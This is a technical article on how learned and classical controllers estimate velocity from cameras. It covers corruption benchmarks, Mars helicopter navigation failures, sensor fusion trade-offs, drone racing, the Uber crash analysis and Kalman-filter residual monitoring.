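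### Velocity error under corruption in driving

*RoboBEV* (2023) directly measures the error in detectors' velocity estimates for other road users. It applies eight kinds of corruption to the nuScenes validation images, each at three strengths. The table shows results for BEVFormer, which like BEVDet4D carries information forward from earlier frames, and for a version that uses only current images. The last column gives BEVFormer's average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well it finds objects.

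| Images | Velocity error with history (m/s) | Velocity error without history (m/s) | Average precision with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Too bright | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Lost frames | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Lost cameras | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Motion blur | 0.93 | 1.12 | 0.15 |
| Low light | 1.03 | 1.21 | 0.14 |
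| Snow | 1.09 | 1.25 | 0.07 |

Extra brightness lowered average precision by a fifth but nearly doubled the velocity error. A test that measured only detection would have greatly underestimated the damage. Without earlier frames, the same corruption raised the velocity error by only 6%, so most of the damage was to the information those frames provided. Using earlier frames reduced the error by 0.50 m/s on clean images, but only by 0.11 to 0.19 m/s on corrupted ones.

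The lower rows are harder to interpret. In snow the detector misses most objects, and the velocity error excludes missed objects. The benchmark also assigns a fixed error of 1 m/s to rarely detected classes, which pulls very poor results towards 1 m/s. The rows for brightness and fog are more informative because BEVFormer still detected most of the objects it had detected in clean images.

The effect of using history also seems to depend on how a network stores it. Under corruption, BEVFormer, which updates a memory at every frame, kept 60% of its overall score with history and 69% without it. The small version of BEVerse, which uses a fixed number of past frames, kept 50% with history and 30% without it. *RoboBEV* suggests that errors accumulate in BEVFormer's memory. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024)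 later reported support for this. The error in BEVFormer's internal values grew over successive corrupted frames, though it remained below that of the version without history.

*RobustSpring* (2025) tests the measurement of image motion, the step before estimating velocity. It applies 20 corruptions, made consistent over time, to the images given to 17 networks that estimate optical flow, depth from two cameras, or motion in three dimensions. Overall, the networks were highly sensitive to the corruptions. The benchmark measures how much a network's output changes when the images are corrupted, so a network that always gave the same wrong answer would look robust. Engineers should therefore read this score alongside the error on clean images.

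### Robot policies tested in 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests of vision-language-action models measure whether the robot completes its task and do not report velocity. Many modify LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven policies that succeeded in 79–97% of trials under normal conditions. With changes to the images, instructions, measurements or motor commands, their success rates fell to 40–63%.

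A published average for motion blur is a poor guide to how a particular policy will perform. The seven policies kept 46% of their normal success under blur on average, but the worst kept 2% and the best 69%. Delayed actions did similar damage on average, but the range was much narrower, at 42–59%.

Success under normal conditions does not reliably predict success on changed images either. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models using the image changes from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). The most robust model, which succeeded in 85% of the changed trials, ranked below several others on the original tasks. Moving the camera lowered the average success rate to 58%, while changing the lighting lowered it much less. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that moving the camera led policies to misjudge where the target was. For a policy that has learned to infer speed from images, a new viewpoint also changes how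 many pixels of motion correspond to a given speed.

The timing of a change also affects the result. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested the X-VLA policy on 1,000 cases with a mild camera shift. X-VLA succeeded in 68% with the original view, 36% when it started in the shifted view, and 52% when the camera shifted partway through. Starting in the familiar view let the robot make progress before the change. But some policies failed cases when the camera shifted partway through, even though they could solve the same cases when they started in the shifted view. For a policy that uses past frames, one possible cause is that the history mixes two viewpoints, so the whole scene appears to jump.

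Some faults do not affect the images. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine policies under changes to eleven aspects of the robot's hardware, including motor strength and control rate. Training on altered images did not protect the policies against faults that left the images unchanged. The control rate matters for inferring velocity because changing it can alter the time between the frames the policy receives.

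In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), a real robot placed a cup on a coaster using corrupted camera images. Moderate corruption changed the joint angles its policy chose by 0.63 degrees, close to the policy's normal random variation. Even in strong artificial low light, the robot succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials. Under stronger blur, a network that restored the images removed 76–92% of the change in the robot's actions. The whole image pipeline took less than 10 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control step. The policy has little need for velocity in this task, so restoration still needs testing on moving objects. A network that restores each frame slightly differently could add false motion.

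### What training on corrupted images can fix

Data augmentation means altering training images so that a network learns to cope with variation. RAD, for example, uses random shifts. In Stone and colleagues' tests, these shifts raised Soft Actor-Critic's score from 265 to 836 on clean images, but only from 94 to 182 on images with easy, fixed changes.

When a controller infers velocity from a stack of frames, an alteration to the images should normally be the same in every frame. Suppose an object's displacement between frames varies around zero with a standard deviation of 6 pixels. Shifting each frame independently by up to 5 pixels during training adds false displacements with a standard deviation of 4.5 pixels. The estimate with the smallest squared error is then 64% of the measured displacement, so a network that learns it will underestimate speed on steady images. Independent shifts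 make sense only if the real camera shakes in this way.

Xie, Kong and colleagues retrained five driving detectors on corrupted images. The table gives BEVFormer's nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with several error measures, including velocity error.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Motion blur | 0.270 | 0.403 |
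| Low light | 0.252 | 0.364 |
| Snow | 0.186 | 0.381 |
| Lost cameras | 0.315 | 0.327 |
| Lost frames | 0.302 | 0.307 |

The training helped a lot with blur, darkness and snow but hardly at all with missing images. Even the large gains are optimistic estimates, because the detectors trained on the same kinds of artificial corruption that the test used.

Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D, a detector that uses single images, on daytime scenes and tested it on real night-time images. Adding artificial corruption to its training raised its detection score at night from 0.085 to 0.125, but also raised its velocity error from 1.85 to 2.27 m/s, which the detection score alone would not have shown. The night result is uncertain because the detector found very few objects with either kind of training, and not necessarily the same ones. In rain, training with corruption reduced the velocity error from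 1.71 to 1.57 m/s.

To cope with missing images, a network may need training that specifically teaches it to fill the gaps. Xie and colleagues tested a method that hides parts of the input early in training and has the network reconstruct them. It raised another detector's score from 0.235 to 0.276 with lost cameras and from 0.234 to 0.272 with lost frames. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) applies a related idea to a two-armed robot, withholding one type of input during training. It tests the loss of all cameras with only five trials per condition, so one success changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

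Other methods, such as *RobustVLA* (2025), train the policy to choose the same action for clean and altered images. This is sensible for changes in colour or brightness, but it would be a mistake for alterations that change the apparent motion, because the policy would learn to ignore the differences it needs to infer velocity.

People can also deliberately alter images or objects to mislead a controller. Xie and colleagues cite research in which such attacks, some using altered physical objects, made 3D perception systems fail. The benchmarks described here measure average performance under ordinary faults, but an attacker looks for the worst case, so neither a good score on fog or blur nor training on those corruptions is evidence that a controller can resist attack. A machine that strangers can approach needs a separate security assessment, preferably by people who did not build it.

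### Two failures of a Mars helicopter

Ingenuity, a small helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, had two serious navigation failures that illustrate the effects of wrong time stamps and lost texture. Its navigation was classical, not learned. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured acceleration and rotation, and software added these up to estimate position, velocity and tilt. A downward-facing camera took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software used the time stamp to predict where known features on the ground should appear, then used the difference between their predicted and actual positions to correct its estimates.

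On its sixth flight, in May 2021, the helicopter was flying at 4 m/s, 10 m above the ground. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the system lost a single image about 54 seconds into the flight, and every later image arrived with an inaccurate time stamp. The software kept adjusting its estimates to correct errors that did not exist. The helicopter swung back and forth, tilting more than 20 degrees.

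Such a fault can look like motion. If the time stamps were wrong by one frame interval, or 33 milliseconds, the ground features would be 13 cm from where the software predicted. At a steady speed, this looks like a constant error in position. But if the helicopter starts to rotate at 20 degrees per second, the view of the ground shifts by another 12 cm, which the software can wrongly register as sideways movement. The controller responds by tilting the helicopter, which changes the mismatch again.

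Ingenuity still landed within about 5 m of its target, which NASA attributes mainly to two design choices. Engineers had designed the control loop to tolerate large errors, including errors in timing. The software also stopped using camera images during the last part of the descent, so the oscillation ended before touchdown. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* explains that the designers made this second choice because dust kicked up by the rotors might obscure the images.

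On its last flights, the helicopter flew over sand ripples with few visible features, though its designers had intended the camera system for flat ground with plenty of pebbles. In a briefing reported by SpaceNews, the engineers said that navigation began having problems on flight 70 and triggered an emergency landing on flight 71. The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times what it was designed for, without apparent damage.

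Flight 72, in January 2024, was a short vertical hop to 12 m. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter began to descend after 19 seconds, and at around 20 seconds the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter was on the ground by 32 seconds. In the most likely scenario, navigation errors caused the helicopter to land with a high sideways speed, and the impact on a slope tilted it so abruptly that all four rotor blades broke.

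An IMU cannot replace the missing images for long. Ingenuity could land safely with a sideways speed of up to 0.5 m/s, and an acceleration error of just over 0.04 m/s² would exceed that limit after 12 seconds. On Mars, an error of about 0.6 degrees in the estimated tilt is enough to cause this, because the software then counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration.

The investigators had little data, and JPL notes that other scenarios remain possible. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, told the briefing that steep slopes may have contributed, and that fatigue or unseen damage from flight 71 could have broken the blades just before landing. The weak visual information is better established than the exact order of events at touchdown.

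Both faults can affect learned systems too. A neural network cannot measure motion over bare sand if the images contain no trace of it, and wrong time stamps will cause errors in any estimator that combines a camera with an IMU. But if a policy stacks frames and ignores time stamps, the image lost on flight 6 would disturb its estimate for just a few frames, provided new images arrived at the usual rate. The two flights do not show what speed a learned network would output when the ground lacks texture, so engineers have to test it.

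### A test list

Most corruption tests vary only the strength of a fault. Tests of velocity inference should also vary when the fault starts, how long it lasts and whether it changes between frames. Engineers should run these tests in closed loop, on a simulator or a safely restrained machine, and record the velocity error and the commands as well as the success rate. They should also do enough runs to estimate the success rate reliably. If a controller succeeds 80% of the time, the success rate measured over ten runs has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

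1. **Frozen frames.** Repeat one frame, then freeze the image for 0.1, 0.5 and 2 seconds. Try single freezes and random ones, with both old and new time stamps.
2. **Missing frames.** Drop the same total number of frames singly and in bursts. Then cut off a camera for good at different points in the task. The benchmark in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this at 30%, 45% and 60% of the policy's normal completion time.
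3. **Time stamps.** Add a constant error, a random error for each frame, and a sudden error that starts mid-run and persists, as on Ingenuity's sixth flight. Change the frame rate as well.
4. **Camera position.** Apply the same shift, roll and zoom in three ways: from the start of the run, as a sudden change partway through, and as shaking that changes every frame.
5. **Blur and light.** Raise each fault slowly, then switch it on and off every few frames. Include real changes in room light, since artificial darkening leaves out the camera's own adjustments.
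6. **Texture.** Remove visible features gradually until tracking fails, and note the machine's speed and height when it does. Repeat the test during a turn or descent.
7. **False motion.** Move the background or a shadow while the object stays still, then move both in the same direction and in opposite directions.
8. **Critical moments.** Apply short faults just before a grasp, a turn or a landing. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) varies both how often corruption occurs and the phase of the task in which it appears.
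9. **Combinations.** Pair faults that are likely to occur together, such as low light with blur, or a lost frame with a wrong time stamp.
10. **Recovery.** End each fault while the machine is still running, and measure how long the velocity estimate and the motion take to return to normal.

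## Deciding whether cameras alone are enough

If a controller fails tests like these, adding a sensor may help, but only if it measures the velocity the controller is missing. A drone alone in a hall needs only its own velocity, while a car also needs the velocities of the vehicles and people around it. Many sensors measure a machine's own velocity but give no information about the velocities of things around it, or the reverse.

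The term "vision-only" can hide this difference. A car sold as vision-only usually still measures its own motion with wheel sensors and an IMU, and relies on cameras alone just for other road users.

### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | Direct measurement | Machine's own velocity | Velocity of other objects | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Directions to points | From successive frames, if the scale is known | From successive frames, if the scale is known | Darkness, glare, fog, blank surfaces |
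| IMU | Acceleration and rotation rate | By adding up acceleration | None | Drift, overload |
| Wheel sensor | Wheel rotation | Rotation rate times wheel radius | None | Slip |
| Doppler radar | Distance, and speed along the line of sight | From echoes off stationary surroundings | Only the part along the line of sight | Crossing motion, stray echoes |
| Lidar | Distance | By matching successive scans | Usually from successive scans | Fog, spray, partly hidden objects |

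An IMU's velocity estimate drifts, as in the Ingenuity example, because software computes it by adding up measured accelerations, errors included. The IMU's gyroscopes measure rotation rate directly, so that measurement does not drift in the same way. Software can use it to subtract the effect of the camera's rotation from optical flow.

A worn tyre causes only a small error in the speed measured by a wheel sensor. If the wheel's radius shrinks from 32 to 31.5 cm, the measured speed is 1.6% too high. A locked wheel on ice causes a far larger error, because the sensor reads zero while the car slides.

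Doppler radar can measure another object's speed without comparing positions. A radar that transmits at frequency $f_0$ receives an echo whose frequency has shifted by

$$\Delta f=\frac{2v_r f_0}{c},$$

where $v_r$ is the closing speed and $c$ the speed of light. For a 77 GHz car radar, 10 m/s causes a shift of about 5.1 kHz. The measurement avoids the delay of a long window, but it covers only motion along the line of sight. Suppose a pedestrian 20 m ahead and 2 m to the left walks to the right at 1.5 m/s. Once the software subtracts the car's own motion, only 0.15 m/s of the pedestrian's speed is left in the Doppler reading. The rest has to come from successive positions.

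Most lidars measure only distance, so velocity has to be inferred from successive scans, just as it is from successive camera images. If each scan locates an object to within 3 cm and the lidar makes ten scans a second, a velocity estimate from two scans has an error of 0.42 m/s. When Caesar and colleagues tested a learned lidar detector on nuScenes, its velocity error was 1.21 m/s with a single scan and 0.30 m/s with ten. A lidar also measures only the near side of an object. As a parked lorry comes into view from behind a wall, the centre of its visible part shifts, which can look like motion. Some newer lidars also measure Doppler shift.

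### Failures that happen together

Suppose a camera's velocity estimate is badly wrong 1% of the time, and so is a second sensor's. The probability that both are wrong at once is

$$P(\text{both})=P(\text{camera wrong})\times P(\text{second wrong}\mid\text{camera wrong}).$$

If the camera and the second sensor fail independently, the probability that both are wrong at once is 0.01%, compared with 1% for the camera alone. If the second sensor is wrong in half of the cases where the camera is wrong, the probability is 0.5%, so adding it only halves the risk. A second camera behind the same fogged windscreen would hardly help, because the fog would obscure both views.

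Sensors can also share a clock, a power supply or the software that combines them. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, a working camera and a working IMU produced a bad estimate because their time stamps no longer matched.

The software must also handle disagreements between sensors. Suppose a camera measures a car's speed with a typical error of 0.3 m/s and a radar with 0.1 m/s. The standard way to combine them weights each measurement by the inverse of its squared error, so the radar gets 90% of the weight. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the software mistakes a radar echo from a stationary bridge for the car's echo, the combined estimate falls to 2.5 m/s, and the vehicle using that estimate may brake hard for no reason.

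A simple check would catch a difference that large, but comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong. A third sensor or a physical model may identify it, since no car loses 25 m/s in a tenth of a second. Braking whenever either sensor indicates danger reduces missed hazards, but the car then also brakes for both sensors' false alarms.

### What racing drones achieve with few sensors

Drone racing is the best case for doing without extra sensors. Human pilots race using only the drone's camera feed, and *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which a professional reached 25.6 m/s. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) limited autonomous drones to one forward-facing camera and an IMU. The drones had to fly two laps through square gates in a hall with no external tracking system.

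*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, also called MonoRace. *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025) and *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describe two related projects that used learned policies with even less sensor data. The table shows each system's inputs.

| System | Inputs | Source of velocity | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
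| Dream to Fly | Colour images, 64 by 64 pixels | Implicit, in the memory of a world model | 9 m/s |
| SkyDreamer | Gate outlines, 64 by 64 pixels; gyroscopes; motor speeds; map of the gates | World model trained to output velocity | 21 m/s |
| MonoRace | Camera; accelerometers; gyroscopes; map of the gates; model of the drone | Kalman filter | 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) |

**Dream to Fly** comes closest to flying on images alone. Its policy chose the total thrust and the rotation rates, and the drone's flight controller, which has its own gyroscopes, carried them out. The drone was real, but a simulator rendered the images a camera would have captured from its position. Verraest and colleagues note that this kind of test relies on an external motion-capture system. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to real camera images remains a challenge.

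Two reinforcement learning methods without a world model both failed to learn to fly the track in 20 million steps. These methods used an image network followed by ordinary layers, and the paper mentions no memory or frame stack, so they may have failed partly because they had no way to infer velocity. The world model took about 240 hours to train.

SkyDreamer flew with a real camera. One network marked the gates in each image, and a recurrent world model used the result to choose motor commands. In training, the world model also learned to estimate the drone's position, velocity and tilt, so engineers could read these estimates directly. In simulation, its velocity error was about 0.5 m/s in each direction on a track where the drone reached 13 m/s. This figure comes from 20 simulated drones that all completed their flights, so it leaves out any that crashed.

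Two successive images are very unlikely to have been enough to determine that velocity. In SkyDreamer's small images, a gate 2.7 m wide is less than 7 pixels across from 10 m away. If the drone approaches at 10 m/s, the gate widens by only 0.07 pixel between frames. The world model has to combine many frames with the rotation rates and motor speeds, which largely determine how the drone accelerates. It may also have learned how fast the drone usually flies at each point on the track. A probe given only the drone's position would show how much this contributed, but Verraest and colleagues don't report this test.

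On three small tracks, SkyDreamer completed all 75 laps that Verraest and colleagues counted. They excluded one flight because a small position error kept the software from registering that the drone had passed a gate. They also had to cover a background object that the network kept mistaking for a gate. On a larger track, where the drone reached 21 m/s by its own estimate, five of six flights succeeded. The drone that crashed had its camera mounted at an angle outside the range used in training.

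**MonoRace** combines neural networks with classical methods. One network marks the gates, and classical software finds their corners and calculates the drone's position from the gates' known size and location. A Kalman filter combines these positions with the IMU's readings to estimate velocity, and a second network turns the estimated state into motor commands 500 times a second.

The drone won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. It finished the first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in any heat was 19.14 seconds. The published results give no finishing time for a human pilot in any heat against MonoRace, and none for either side in the final. The tournament therefore shows that the drone was faster than the human pilots when it finished, but it is weaker evidence of how reliably the drone finished. The most reliable MonoRace controller,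 a slower one, succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights.

### When both of MonoRace's sensors failed

MonoRace's accelerometers could measure up to 16 g. Hard manoeuvres and vibration exceeded that limit, and the resulting errors quickly ruined the state estimate and caused several crashes. Bahnam and colleagues replaced the measured acceleration with one calculated from a model of the drone whenever the two differed too much, and made the filter rely more on the camera at those moments. With the controller that won the time trial, two of four flights crashed before the change and none of three after it. Even if half of all flights still crashed, three in a row would succeed one time in eight. Replaying the recordings of the failed flights gives better evidence, because the corrected filter tracked the drone all the way to the crash.

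The camera's cable bent under high thrust and picked up interference from other electronics, which damaged between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights. On one flight, the drone completed the course with half its images damaged. On another, with 75% damaged, it flew more than 25 m without a usable image, passed one gate and hit the next.

At 20 m/s, the drone covers 25 m in 1.25 seconds. In that time, an acceleration error of 1 m/s² moves the estimated position by 0.78 m, which is more than the 0.75 m from the gate's centre to its edge. The drone could produce about 7 g of thrust, and a 1.5% error in predicting that thrust would cause an acceleration error of about 1 m/s².

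Hard acceleration disturbed both the camera and the accelerometers, so their failures were not independent. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have overestimated reliability. The drone model helped because neither vibration nor a loose cable affects it, though it has other errors.

### Why the gates matter

Visual-inertial odometry without known landmarks was not enough for this race. *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems* (Novák, Petrlík and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical system a Czech team used to reach the final four of 210 teams. The researchers tested it on an outdoor track at up to 10 m/s and compared its estimates with precise satellite positioning.

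| Estimate | Position error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) | Rotation rate error (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-inertial odometry alone | 16.7 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Corrected with known gates and direct IMU readings | 0.54 | 1.26 | 0.10 |

The gates removed nearly all the position error but only 18% of the velocity error. Position drift can be large even when velocity is fairly accurate, because a steady error of 0.3 m/s adds up to 18 m in a minute. A drone whose position estimate is off by 16 m cannot find the next gate. The rotation rate improved mainly because Novák and colleagues took two of its three components directly from the gyroscopes.

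*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from the team that came third. Plain curtains surrounded the track, so the gates were the main visual landmarks. Using the gates to correct the odometry cut the average position error from 1.04 to 0.56 m, but the system took its velocity from the odometry without correction. For a straight race with few gates, the team chose a high speed partly so that drift had less time to build up between gates. They also shortened the camera's exposure to reduce blur, but the darker images made the gates harder to detect.

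Gates of known size and position make velocity much easier to estimate. Their size provides the scale that a single camera cannot measure, and their positions limit drift. The drones also fly the same course repeatedly. A robot in an unfamiliar building has none of these advantages, so MonoRace's results do not show that one camera and an IMU would be enough there.

Extra hardware does not guarantee a win either. Bosello and colleagues' drone had a stereo camera, whose two lenses give distance, but the human pilot still beat it head-to-head, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds to the drone's 5.60. In the January 2026 A2RL final, the human champion MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone, according to the organisers' press release in ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The score was four wins each when the drone hit a gate and could not recover,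 according to Khaleej Times' Arabic report, *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. A researcher from the drone's team told the newspaper that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that turbulence from another drone can disturb the sensors.

None of this tests whether a drone can estimate the velocity of other objects. MonoRace did not detect other drones, and in the 2025 race with four autonomous drones, it caught up with a slower one and crashed into it. Avoiding such collisions is a large part of driving a car.

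### Tesla's removal of radar

In *Transitioning to Tesla Vision*, Tesla announced that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have a forward radar, starting with deliveries in May 2021. The cars kept their eight cameras and the sensors that measured the cars' own motion. The change mainly affected how they estimated the distance and speed of other vehicles.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued on Twitter that when radar and vision give conflicting readings, the software has to choose which to use. He considered vision much more precise, so he preferred improving it to combining the two.

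Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's AI team, gave three examples in a June 2021 talk at a computer-vision workshop. When a car ahead braked hard, the radar repeatedly lost it and found it again, so the combined speed estimate jumped. In the second example, the radar could not measure height well enough to tell a bridge overhead from a stationary vehicle, so the car braked unnecessarily. In the third, the camera-only system began slowing for a parked truck earlier than the system with radar.

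Karpathy also described how Tesla trained its network to estimate distance and speed from video. Software labelled each recording afterwards, so it could use frames from both before and after each moment. This avoids the usual trade-off between noise and delay, because the window of frames can extend equally far in both directions. The network itself still has to estimate distance and speed from past frames alone.

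These are good reasons to remove a poor radar from a system that combines sensors badly. They are weaker as an argument against a second sensor in general:

- Disagreement is useful information. A car with radar can slow down when the two estimates conflict, but without it an equally large camera error may go unnoticed.
- The radar's faults were partly specific to its design. Newer imaging radars measure height and direction more finely, which makes a bridge easier to tell from a car.
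- Eight cameras are not eight independent sensors. Darkness, fog or low sun can affect several at once, and they share the same network.
- Tesla chose the examples and ran the comparison. A few recordings cannot show how often each system makes a dangerous mistake.

Tesla temporarily limited the speed of its steering assistance and increased the minimum following distance on the first cars without radar. The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety withdrew the Model 3's top safety award, then restored it after testing the version without radar. Such tests show that cameras can be enough to brake for a clearly visible target at moderate speed. They do not cover poor visibility, which federal investigators later examined.

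Musk has also argued that cameras should be enough because people drive using their eyes. Human driving shows that images can contain enough information for driving, but not that a given camera and network extract it. People also feel acceleration, and they slow down in fog.

### Velocity errors with cameras, radar and lidar

The nuScenes driving benchmark allows a more direct comparison because it measures the average velocity error for detected road users. *CenterFusion* (Nabati and Qi, 2020) added radar to a detector that used single images, and the error fell from 1.63 to 0.61 m/s. *Sparse4D v3* (Lin, Pei and colleagues, 2023) used only cameras but carried information forward from earlier frames. The table compares these learned systems with others on the same test set.

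| System | Year | Sensors for detection | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDIS | 2019 | Camera, single images | 1.55 |
| CenterFusion | 2020 | Camera and radar | 0.61 |
| BEVDet4D | 2022 | Cameras, with an earlier frame | 0.30 |
| Sparse4D v3 | 2023 | Cameras, with memory | 0.21 |
| PointPillars | 2019 | Lidar, several scans | 0.32 |
| Megvii | 2019 | Lidar, several scans | 0.25 |
| MambaFusion | 2026 | Several types of sensor | 0.22 |

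Radar greatly reduced velocity error when the detector had only one image. But adding earlier frames to a camera system reduced the error further, and recent camera systems match the lidar systems of 2019. Cameras no longer have a clear disadvantage on this measure.

The figures do not show that the sensors are interchangeable, because each average excludes objects the system missed, and the camera systems that use earlier frames get their estimate of the car's own motion partly from lidar. The benchmark also calculates true velocities from labelled positions half a second apart, so detecting a sudden change within that time does little to improve a radar's score.

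Most importantly, an average over ordinary driving is a poor guide to the rare conditions in which a second sensor would matter. BEVFormer's velocity error, for example, doubled in artificial fog. Comparing each sensor's error at the moments when a particular car's cameras are most wrong would settle whether cameras alone are enough for that car, but published averages do not provide this comparison.

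### A crash with lidar, radar and cameras

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) explains why the car did not brake in time.

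The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then changed the classification several more times, including to a bicycle. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but stopped using those positions each time the classification changed. It often treated her as stationary or as moving along a lane, although the sensors had recorded her moving steadily across the road.

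Each reset left the car with no motion history, like a controller that sees only a single frame. Radar could not replace that history because it measures speed along the line of sight, and the pedestrian was crossing the car's path, so most of her velocity was perpendicular to that line. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s, she would have covered more than 7 m since the first detection. A line fitted to her positions, however the software classified her, would have shown that she was about to enter the car's lane.

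The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and was roughly 110 m away when it first detected her. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 29 m to stop. The software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for another second, as it was designed to do in case of a false alarm.

Other failures contributed to the crash, including software that did not consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. The safety board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety procedures. The crash shows that detecting an object with several sensors is no substitute for keeping a record of its motion, but it does not show that cameras alone would have done better.

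### Questions to answer before choosing

- Whose velocity does the controller need? An IMU or wheel sensors can improve the machine's own estimate, often cheaply, but neither can measure an approaching car.
- Which direction of motion is dangerous? Radar is well suited to a car braking ahead. For a person stepping into the road, accurate positions over several frames matter more.
- What supplies the scale? A single camera needs an object of known size, a known height above the ground, or another sensor. If the machine will work among unfamiliar objects, tests with known gates are poor evidence.
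- How long can the images be missing? If the machine tolerates a velocity error of $e$ and its IMU has an acceleration error of $b$, it has about $e/b$ seconds. With $e=0.5$ m/s and $b=0.05$ m/s², that is ten seconds. A car may be able to stop in that time, but a drone over water may have nowhere to land.
- Does the second sensor work when the camera fails? Engineers should record both under the worst expected conditions and count how often they fail together. Separate failure rates are not enough.
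- What will the machine do when the sensors disagree? If nobody can specify a safe response, such as slowing down, the extra sensor may cause as many problems as it solves.
- Can a learned policy misuse the new input? A policy that receives measured speed may learn to keep a stopped car stopped, as in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments. A separate estimator or emergency brake can use the sensor without giving the policy this shortcut.
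- What does a failure cost? A racing team may accept a crash in every eight or nine flights in return for speed. Near people, the case for cameras alone needs evidence from far more operation, including the conditions in which the cameras are least reliable.

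## Noticing in service that the estimate has failed

Whatever sensors a machine carries, its velocity estimate will sometimes be wrong in service. In a laboratory, engineers can find these errors by comparing the estimate with motion capture. In service nobody knows the true velocity, so the machine needs a runtime monitor, software that checks for indirect signs of failure and triggers a response. The monitor has to raise an alarm early enough for the response to work, but not so often that people ignore it or switch it off.

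### Comparing each measurement with the prediction

A Kalman filter predicts where an object will appear in the next frame. The difference $r$ between the measured and predicted positions is the most direct evidence of trouble, and the filter also calculates how large $r$ should normally be. If the position error is $s$ and the filter corrects its position estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of each difference, the standard deviation of $r$ is

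$$\sigma_r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}.$$

In the earlier example of a filter whose settings allow for too little braking, $s=7.5$ mm and $\alpha=0.29$, so $\sigma_r$ is 8.9 mm. If the errors are Gaussian and nothing is wrong, $r$ exceeds $1.96\,\sigma_r$, or 17 mm, in 5% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that produces 1.5 false alarms every second.

One remedy is to raise the threshold. An hour contains 108,000 frames, so getting one false alarm an hour requires a threshold of about $4.4\,\sigma_r$, or 39 mm. Another remedy is to keep the 17 mm threshold but raise an alarm only when four frames in a row exceed it. If the differences are independent, a false alarm then occurs about every hour and a half.

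Both remedies delay the alarm. Suppose the object is moving at 2 m/s and starts to brake at 4 m/s². Without noise, $r$ passes 39 mm in the sixth frame, 0.2 seconds after braking starts, and the persistence test raises its alarm one frame later. By the sixth frame the object has slowed by 0.8 m/s, but the filter's estimate has fallen by only 0.2 m/s.

The persistence test does worse when a fault shows only intermittently. If a fault pushes $r$ over the threshold in a random half of the frames, it takes 30 frames on average to get four in a row over the threshold. That is one second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m. The persistence test can also miss a fault. If the tracker jumps 60 mm onto another part of the object and stays there, $r$ is above 17 mm for only three frames before the filter adjusts. The stricter single-frame test catches the jump at once, so it makes sense to run both.

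Real tracking errors include more large outliers than a Gaussian distribution predicts, so engineers should set thresholds from recordings of normal operation. The recordings need to be long, because three hours without a false alarm only rules out, with 95% confidence, false-alarm rates above about one an hour.

A policy that estimates velocity only implicitly produces no such difference. A world model comes closest, because software can compare the internal state the model predicted with the state it infers after processing the frame. But this difference has no physical units, and a change in the background unrelated to velocity may make it large.

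### Errors that leave the prediction correct

The prediction test checks whether the measurements are consistent with each other, and a wrong estimate can be perfectly consistent. Suppose a mistaken distance multiplies every measured position by $c$. An object at position $p$ with speed $v$ then appears at $cp$, and the filter settles on a speed of $cv$. In the next frame,

$$r=c\,(p+vD)-(cp+cvD)=0,$$

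where $D$ is the time between frames. This holds for any $c$, so the estimated speed can be 10% or 50% too high without raising an alarm. Steady tracker drift passes in the same way, because the filter simply adds the drift to the speed.

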